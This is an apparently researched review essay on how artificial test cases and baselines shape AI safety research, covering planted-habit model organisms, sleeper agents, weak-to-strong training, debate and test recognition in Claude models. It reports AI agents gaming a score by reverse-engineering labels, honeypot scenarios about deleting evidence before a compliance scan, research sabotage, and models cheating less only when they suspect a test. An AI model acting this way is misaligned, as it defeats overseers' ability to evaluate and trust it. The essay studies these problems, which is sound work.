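The team then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that has the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in the trained models themselves. For students of DPO teachers, the rate was 5.6%. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies and is never trained on the artificial data that planted the habit, which may be why it shows fewer obvious signs of it.

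Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues proposed, was unreliable here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made detection substantially harder twice, substantially easier twice and hardly changed it in the other four. This may be partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the habits equally strong. In the earlier study, extra data sometimes weakened the planted beliefs, which would by itself make them harder to find.

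The habits were harmless and the models tiny, so we can learn little from these percentages about detecting deception in a leading model. The variation between training methods is harder to dismiss. If the detection rate for a preference for Italian food depends this much on how the preference was trained, a success rate from a single method is weak evidence about any other model, including one whose bad behaviour nobody planted.

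### When damage makes detection harder

The evidence so far suggests that artificial test cases make the tools look better than they are, but such cases can also make tools look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that narrow training often damages a model, and that some tools work less well on damaged models.

They propose three checks on an organism. It should show the planted behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present. It should keep the original model's general knowledge and quality of conversation. Its reasoning and activations should also look natural. To measure this, they test whether an AI judge can tell its reasoning from the original model's, and they count the words related to the planted behaviour that appear in the activation difference Minder's team used.

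By these standards, many of the Pando models were in poor condition. Wang and colleagues examined 80 that had not been trained to give explanations. Their conversation score had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their natural reasoning score to 47%. Because these models had learned to output only "yes" or "no", some produced nothing when asked for a reason, which would make asking the model seem a worse method than it is. Retraining with DPO on the same hidden rules repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

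The same pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A team that tried the logit lens only on a damaged model organism might therefore wrongly reject the method.

The effect doesn't always run in this direction. Wang and colleagues also built models with planted medical biases and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that kept better conversational ability. All of these are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the damage itself changed the tools' results.

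They advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. Adding it made their medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. One collection was full of formatted lists, and the model trained with it used bullet points in 11.1% of its answers, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The activation traces that such data is meant to remove were almost absent from these models anyway.

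Their preferred remedy is to average the weights of the organism and the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and loses the behaviour entirely at q = 0. For a model with an age bias, q = 0.8 kept the bias at about full strength and moved the model closer to the original in other respects. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to use. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also calls for more natural organisms, after finding that many published ones had lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

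### The case for easy test beds

Easy cases are useful while researchers are still building a tool, because without a known answer they can't tell a broken tool from a model with nothing to find. Before running its expensive audits, Sheshadri's team used 12 of its models to check whether each tool's output contained any clue to the known behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that failing an easy test is informative even though passing one isn't. If a tool can't recover a rule based on three labelled facts, it is unlikely to uncover a vague hidden goal in a much larger model. This argument is good as long as the test is easier in every way that matters to the tool. The Pando models had simple rules, but they were also damaged, which may have hurt the logit lens especially. Before giving up on a tool that fails, a team should try it on an organism that has kept its general abilities.

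For some dangers, a detector should pick up the traces left by planting the behaviour. Anthropic's sleeper agents also represented poisoning, in which an attacker secretly fine-tunes a model to misbehave later. A company checking for poisoning could reasonably look for traces of narrow training, but it shouldn't rely on finding them, because an attacker could use distillation or another method that leaves fewer.

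Natural faults in current models are not always a better guide to future systems either. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a response to DeepMind's change of direction, argues that constructed cases will usually be closer to the problems that matter. Future systems may be aware of their situation, expensive to evaluate and possibly scheming against their developers, while the faults of current models are often easy to expose. Cloud and Slocum add that a future schemer's intentions, much like a planted fact, might be prominent in its activations even when they aren't relevant. If so, the artificial models would be realistic after all, but nobody has yet shown this.

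The sleeper agent result justifies trying a simple probe on any suspicious model, since the probe detected a planted behaviour that safety training hadn't removed and direct questions hadn't revealed. The result doesn't show how often such a probe would miss a model that learned to deceive on its own. Comparisons between tools are more reliable where different suites agree. SAEs and the logit lens added little in both Pando and AuditBench, and results from both suites support using a conversation with the model as the baseline for any white-box tool. The success rates are specific to the recipes used to plant the behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one recipe could create false confidence.

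Test cases that are more natural would help settle the rest, but they are harder to make. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to produce scheming without ever demonstrating it to the model, describes a trade-off between how reliably a model organism shows a behaviour and how plausibly ordinary training could have produced it.

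## Stand-in experiments for supervising AI stronger than its supervisors

While model organisms imitate AI systems with hidden faults, other stand-ins imitate the problem of training an AI that is better at a task than the people supervising it. Developers shape today's language models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing those that score well. This method works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can reliably check whether it is safe to run. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems reliably even when the systems outperform their supervisors.

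To test a method for supervising AI stronger than its supervisors, researchers need to know the right answers, but the method is meant for questions whose answers they don't know. They get around this by giving the job to a weaker supervisor, such as a small model or a person without the relevant expertise, and scoring the result with an answer key that the supervisor doesn't have.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

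Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. (Collin Burns had earlier led the work on contrast-consistent search.) The team fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then the team fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To see how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

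PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15 / 30, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. The formula has the same form as simple baseline strength and is just as unstable when the gap is small.

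A student can beat its teacher if it already understands the task from its original training, because the labels then only need to show it which task to do. Burns's team tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computing in training as the smallest. Their simplest method, naive fine-tuning, just trained the student on the weak labels.

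| Task | PGR with naive fine-tuning | Most helpful added technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Bootstrapping: a clear improvement, especially for large students |
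| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence loss rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. Bootstrapping uses a chain of models, each labeling data for a slightly larger one. Neither technique worked everywhere. The confidence loss made small students slightly worse, and bootstrapping did little for the language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences.

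The preference task had the worst results, and it deserves the most attention because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's training from human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, though they found the overall results highly encouraging.

Naive fine-tuning also succeeds only because the student doesn't fully learn to imitate its supervisor. With unlimited data, it would learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and the PGR would fall to zero. Students in the experiment were already starting to learn those mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

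Burns's team described two main differences from the real problem, both of which could make the results too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may find it easy to imitate human errors. The same failure occurs in the Alignment Research Center's story about the security camera. The students in the experiment, however, had never learned to predict the errors of small models, and larger students copied those errors less often.

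The other difference is that the students had probably seen people do similar tasks in their original training data. A superhuman ability might have no such examples, which could make it harder to bring out. One of the team's results suggests that some of the tested abilities were easy to bring out. On seven sets of language questions, the largest models often did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers. In a more encouraging experiment on images, an old classifier supervised a newer model that had seen no labels in its original training, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

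### AI agents set to raise the score

Later researchers had the clear goal of recovering more of the gap than naive fine-tuning did. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student learns from its own answer when it seems to know the right one. This method outperformed those that always use the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the approach to tasks with many steps, and its students recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model that learned from experts.

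In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

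Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting people's preferences between chat answers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was unequal because the agents were free to invent new methods and worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working day and night for a week would total only 336. The 0.23 is therefore a fair measure of what a week of tuning achieves, but not of the best that people could do.

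Whether the gains transferred depended on the method and the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. That method relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

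The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model, with Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues call this the agents' most effective method in their summary, but in the full account they describe it as one of the best. Its original PGR was 0.78, while another method had reached 0.93. They suspect that their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too crude. This single failure is weak evidence that none of the agents' methods would transfer, but there was no evidence yet that any of them did.

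The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct labels from how the PGR changed. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat task for the main contest because it was harder to cheat on.

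This kind of cheating shows that a student can get a high PGR by giving the right answers without having learned them from the supervisor. The usual safeguard, a final test on different questions, didn't help in mathematics and coding because the same shortcuts worked on those questions too.

A later study from Anthropic had agents reduce known faults such as deception and flattery, and its best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. That is better transfer, but people can already measure those faults with public benchmarks, so the study didn't test supervision beyond human ability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

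### Debate and consultancy

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student has to learn what it can from poor supervision. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to improve the supervision. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims, so that telling the truth becomes the best way to win.

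Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters and consultants could read the story, but they could show the judge quotations, which a tool checked against the text. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

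| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate, but the size of the benefit depends on the baseline. People were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than when answering alone, and 10 points more accurate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also had the AI systems draft several arguments and use the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, which suggests that training AI systems to win debates might make them more truthful.

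Debate had an advantage here because the judge lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote it. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. In the real problem, a supervisor may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added mathematics, science, logic and image tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. They also introduced a fairer baseline, open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. In the corresponding form of debate, open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must argue against it.

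| Debate compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Consultancy with assigned answers | Debate was more accurate on every type of task |
| Open consultancy | Open debate was less accurate or about equal overall, but much better when the AI had chosen a wrong answer |
| The judge alone | Debate usually helped when the judge couldn't see the text, and otherwise made little or no difference for judges of middling ability |
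| The judge with the hidden text | Debate was less accurate |

A team that ran only the first comparison would have reported a clear success. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. When the AI could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the right one 84% of the time on text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 84% in open consultancy and 50% in ordinary consultancy, with no difference in judging ability.

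Overall accuracy can also make debate look worse than it is. Suppose that debate leads the judge to accept 85% of the AI's right answers and reject half of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy would be

0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.794

or about 79%. That is below the 84% of the judge who believes everything, but the believer never catches a mistake. Catching mistakes matters more if the judgements are going to train the AI, since a judge who approves every answer would reinforce the wrong ones along with the right ones. The results from Kenton's team followed this pattern, so open consultancy was the better method by one measure and debate by the other.

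The fairer baseline depends on what the AI is trying to do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use often resembles consultancy, because a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. If the model is usually trying to be right, open consultancy imitates this use more closely. Assigning wrong answers is closer if the model may mislead people deliberately, but the match is rough because developers had trained the models in these experiments to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending falsehoods.

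### Debate after the weak baseline

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its main baseline. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The debate version added a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem. Debate gave clearly better judgements for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

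In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Among the correct judgements reviewed, one of these judges had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those made with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

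Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. A single independent critique is therefore a strong simple baseline for debate, at least for judging finished answers. The extra rounds might still help in training, which the study didn't test.

The size of the benefit also depended on how well the baseline was set up. For one pair of models, debate beat consultancy by 14 points on the study's 100-point scale with the original instructions to the judge, but by only 7.3 with simpler ones. The simpler instructions improved consultancy's score and left debate's about the same. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate.

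Experiments with people have produced different results from those with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked participants about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is too small a change to be meaningful.

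Because the two groups started at different accuracies, debate's effect may look larger than it was. If the debate group had ignored what they read and guessed, we would expect their accuracy to rise to 50%, and that rise alone is more than half of the observed gain. At the end, the two groups differed by about nine points. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could have been due to chance. Researchers have often used AI judges as cheap substitutes for people, so the difference between human and AI judges affects how far the earlier results apply to human supervision.

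All of these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that had already finished training. Debate's inventors wanted to use it during training, so that the AI systems would learn from the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They compared it with standard training from an AI judge's ratings. They also mention another study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

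### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Before most of this work, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest form of assistance in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, and see how well the ordinary people do with the model's help.

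The participants answered multiple-choice questions either from specialised exams or about a story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
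| People chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The people who chatted with the model did better than unaided people or the model alone. They learned to ask it for facts and quotations they could check, and to distrust its arithmetic. On the exam questions, they closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts, and 40% of the gap between the model's best score and experts.

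Bowman and colleagues called chat a trivial baseline and didn't think it would be enough to supervise more capable systems. Their experiment was also small, and its design favored the method. It had five participants per task, and they left out the best one in each group, who had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Even so, when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

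### Baselines closer to the real problem

Each simple baseline gave later researchers something to improve. Naive fine-tuning led them to try to recover more of the performance gap on questions with known answers, and AI agents eventually recovered almost all of it on one task. Consultancy led debate researchers to look for an advantage over an adviser that was wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues note that the chat experiment was closer to open consultancy. If researchers had started with open consultancy as the baseline, debate would probably have looked less impressive at first.

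A more demanding test of debate would compare it with the judge alone, an ordinary assistant that gives its own best answer, and a single critique of that answer. It would measure separately how often the judge accepted right answers and how often the judge rejected wrong ones. Some judges should be people, and all the methods should get equally careful instructions.

A placebo test would help for weak-to-strong training. Researchers could repeat the procedure with random labels in place of the weak supervisor's. If the PGR stayed high, the correct answers must have come from the student or the method rather than the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues suggest other improvements, such as having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models, and testing whether a student that has learned to rate answers remains reliable when another AI is trained to get high ratings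 from it.

The supervisor's help could also be more realistic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model write critiques instead of supplying answers, because a supervisor may be able to point out a flaw in work it couldn't do itself. The critiques improved strong models in the paper's experiments, but the supervisors were still models and the researchers still had an answer key.

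The hardest condition to imitate is having to choose a method without that key. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without labels may do well on standard benchmarks and then fail without anyone noticing. Bowman's team wanted non-experts to decide when a method was reliable enough to use, with experts checking only afterwards. Wen's agents, by contrast, could ask for a score after every attempt. A closer test would give human or AI researchers a new task and no scores, then have them commit to one method and predict its reliability before anyone compares its answers with the key.

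## First experiments at alignment laboratories and what followed

The main evidence on how first experiments shape later work is what teams have written about themselves, because researchers can't rerun a team's history to see what it would have done after a different result. Three episodes are documented well enough to follow: Anthropic's use of prompting in 2021, Redwood Research's injury filter in 2022, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

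### Prompting as an explicit baseline

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks it a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) wanted to turn such models into helpful, honest and harmless assistants, and deliberately began with the simplest methods they could find.

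The first method was a prompt made of 14 written conversations between people and an imaginary AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all, placed before the user's question. The model then treated the question as the start of another such conversation and answered in the same manner. The prompt was ad hoc and required no further training.

The team tried the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. One test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the better answer in each of about 200 pairs. The prompt's benefits grew with model size and carried over to other tests, including one for toxic language. The prompt also slightly reduced the models' ability, an effect the team called an alignment tax. On programming problems, for instance, it made the smaller models worse but did not harm the larger ones.

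A team that tried the prompt only on small models would have seen most of its drawbacks and little of its benefit, and might have dropped the idea. Askell and colleagues avoided this false negative by testing models in a range of sizes.

The prompt also used up much of the limited amount of text that the models could take in at once. To get around this, the team fine-tuned a copy of each model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it, a method called context distillation. For each piece of text x, training minimises

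loss = Σ p(w | C, x) × log [p(w | C, x) / q(w | x)]

where C is the prompt, p is the original model's probability for the next word w, q is the copy's probability, and the sum runs over all possible next words. The loss is zero when the copy's probabilities match those of the prompted original. The copies did about as well as the prompted models.

The second half of the paper compares ways of training a model on examples of good behaviour. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In ranked preference modelling, it learns to give each answer a score r, and training minimises

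loss = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives two answers equal scores, and falls to 0.13 when it scores the better answer 2 points higher. Ranked preference modelling did much better than imitation and often improved more with model size. When the training data only marked answers as right or wrong, learning to tell the two apart did about as well as imitation.

Askell's team intended these scores to serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Anthropic later used this kind of training in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, still describes the aim as a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant" and cites the 2021 paper for it. It lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among the methods.

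This simple baseline was mostly informative. It gave later methods a score to beat and showed that a large model could already respond politely to ordinary requests when its prompt included the right examples. Prompting remained competitive, and four years later it had the best steering score in AxBench. But the early tests mainly covered ordinary requests, so a good score was weak evidence of how the model would behave if someone tried hard to make it fail or if it had something to gain from misbehaving.

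### An injury filter and its retrospective

At Redwood Research, a nonprofit, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied rare failures because they were concerned about future AI systems for which one mistake could be catastrophic. As a stand-in for that problem, they had a language model continue short passages of fiction and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which someone got hurt.

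The team tried to make the classifier reliable with adversarial training. To find adversarial examples, people looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier would let through. Some had a tool that suggested wording changes to lower the classifier's risk estimate. The team also used automatic paraphrasing.

The first results looked good. The team could set a very cautious threshold, so that the filter blocked a continuation even when the classifier gave a low probability of injury, without noticeably worsening the stories. With this threshold, a baseline classifier cut the share of continuations that described an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training then roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. It did not reduce performance on ordinary passages.

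The baseline failed so rarely on ordinary passages that any improvement there was hard to measure. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 continuations would contain about three failures. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the sample would contain one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for adversarial training therefore came almost entirely from the contractors' search times.

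Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler wrote in a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), that the team's original blog post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. The finished filter still failed on randomly chosen passages, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of these failures.

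Two quick follow-up experiments explain part of the disappointment. The first showed that the classifier had hardly learned from the team's roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. People had labelled 79% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set as injurious, but at a 50% threshold the classifier classified more than 99% of similar held-out rewrites as harmless. In the second, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the cautious threshold.

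A reader, Quintin Pope, found that GPT-3, a much larger model, could recognise the injury in that passage if it went through the text step by step. Another commenter pointed out that this was unsurprising, because the team had built the passage to fool one particular classifier. A fair test would have used the same tools to attack GPT-3, just as an image defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

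Ziegler also doubted that the doubled search times meant much. Contractors often found a simple trick and reused it, and the team updated the classifier only once while the final version of the tools was in use. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise those tricks without getting better at recognising injuries. The instructions also told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They mostly wrote borderline cases as a result, such as a vague hint that someone had cut a throat the day before, so the classifier had few blatant failures to learn from.

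His most important criticism was that the task allowed the classifier to fail simply because it didn't understand that a passage described an injury. A larger model would understand more passages and so fail less often, but this would teach researchers little about alignment. The team worried about catastrophes that take great skill to cause, such as an AI hacking into the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false information. An AI able to do that could also avoid doing it. Ziegler proposed a version of the task closer to this situation, in which only vividly described injuries would count and the team would train the story-writing model instead of a separate filter. A weak model would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would probably know enough about injuries to learn to avoid describing them.

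The experiment misled people at first but later clarified the problem. Ziegler was careful not to replace an overly positive conclusion with an overly negative one. He thought the results showed that researchers shouldn't expect reliability to come easily in a hard setting, but were little evidence of what better execution could achieve in an easier one. The team kept working on adversarial training but moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because waiting for human contractors slowed each round of experiments.

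By Steinhardt's reasoning about the order of experiments, the team had also run its easiest check last. A few hundred adversarial examples might have shown early on whether a classifier can learn from them at all, but the team reported the answer only after it had collected thousands and published the paper. The number of parts that could fail in the opening experiment was more of a problem than its simplicity, because a poor final result couldn't show which part had failed.

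### Tests that the model recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which a model could do something wrong, apparently without being caught. In one, the model is an assistant that has leaked its company's techniques to students. It learns from company emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the situations, while Sonnet 4.5 didn't misbehave in any.

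In more than 80% of its answers, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good scores may not have meant that this kind of misbehaviour was a solved problem.

To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. They used 14 directions in its activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying that the assistant was being tested and one saying that it was talking to a user. Subtracting any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. With some of them, the model also began to misbehave, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most of the others.

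Short accounts of this episode usually give only the fall to 0% and the rise to about 8%. The system card also reports the same experiment on two other sets of tests, where the effect was small or absent.

| Test | Answers that mentioned testing | Misbehaviour, no steering | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
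| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The sabotage result is the best evidence that the model had really improved. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in every answer, but suppressing its recognition of tests produced only one or a few bad actions in 50 attempts, a far lower rate than Sonnet 4's. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that later training had also improved it in other ways.

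Luck may have raised the 8–9% figure, because it is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts. The 0% is also uncertain, because a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still show no misbehavior on 100 prompts about 5% of the time. Steering can also damage a model's reasoning, and the researchers adjusted its strength by trial and error to get the largest effect they could without garbling the text.

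As a control for damage to the model, the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features. This produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause it. But the random features were matched in strength only to the other SAE features. The researchers scaled the directions from pairs of prompts separately, and one of those had the largest effect, so the control doesn't fully rule out damage in that case.

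Sonnet 4's 11% is also a questionable baseline. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly to classify situations as tests or real use, the new model did about as well as earlier ones. The older models may therefore have recognised many tests without mentioning it, and their scores may also have been too good. Anthropic raised the possibility that earlier models had merely "played along".

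Taken alone, the 0% result would have been a false positive, but the fault came to light before release. The model had written in plain English that it suspected a test, so the first warning needed no special tools. Steering then showed that this suspicion affected its behaviour. Anthropic noted that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, so the effect doesn't mean the model was scheming to pass.

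Anthropic changed its methods as well as its conclusions. It added a filter to its automatic auditor, an AI system that invents situations and plays them out with the model, so that some of the implausible situations were rejected. The system card recommended making the examination of models' activations a standard part of pre-release testing. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the tests were many variants of three basic scenarios, and Haiku had shown clear signs of recognising all three.

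### Recognition of tests in 2026

More realistic tests did not stop models from recognizing that they were being tested. How often a model mentions testing also turned out to be a poor measure of whether it recognizes a test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model spoke of being tested less often than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

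Testers responded by measuring more than one thing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately examined how readily and how well the models distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

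One of the newer measurements appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each conversation from the automatic audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of conversations reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), which criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a crime it would otherwise have committed, or refuse a harmless request because it looked like a trap, and both could count towards the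 43%.

A small outside experiment gives one estimate of the effect. It used Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

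This result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single task, but it fits another of peralice's observations. On a wider set of tests built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. But it also exploited an accidental flaw in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark. The wider tests may have made the model look more honest than it is, much as the honeypots did with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

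### The limits of teams' own accounts

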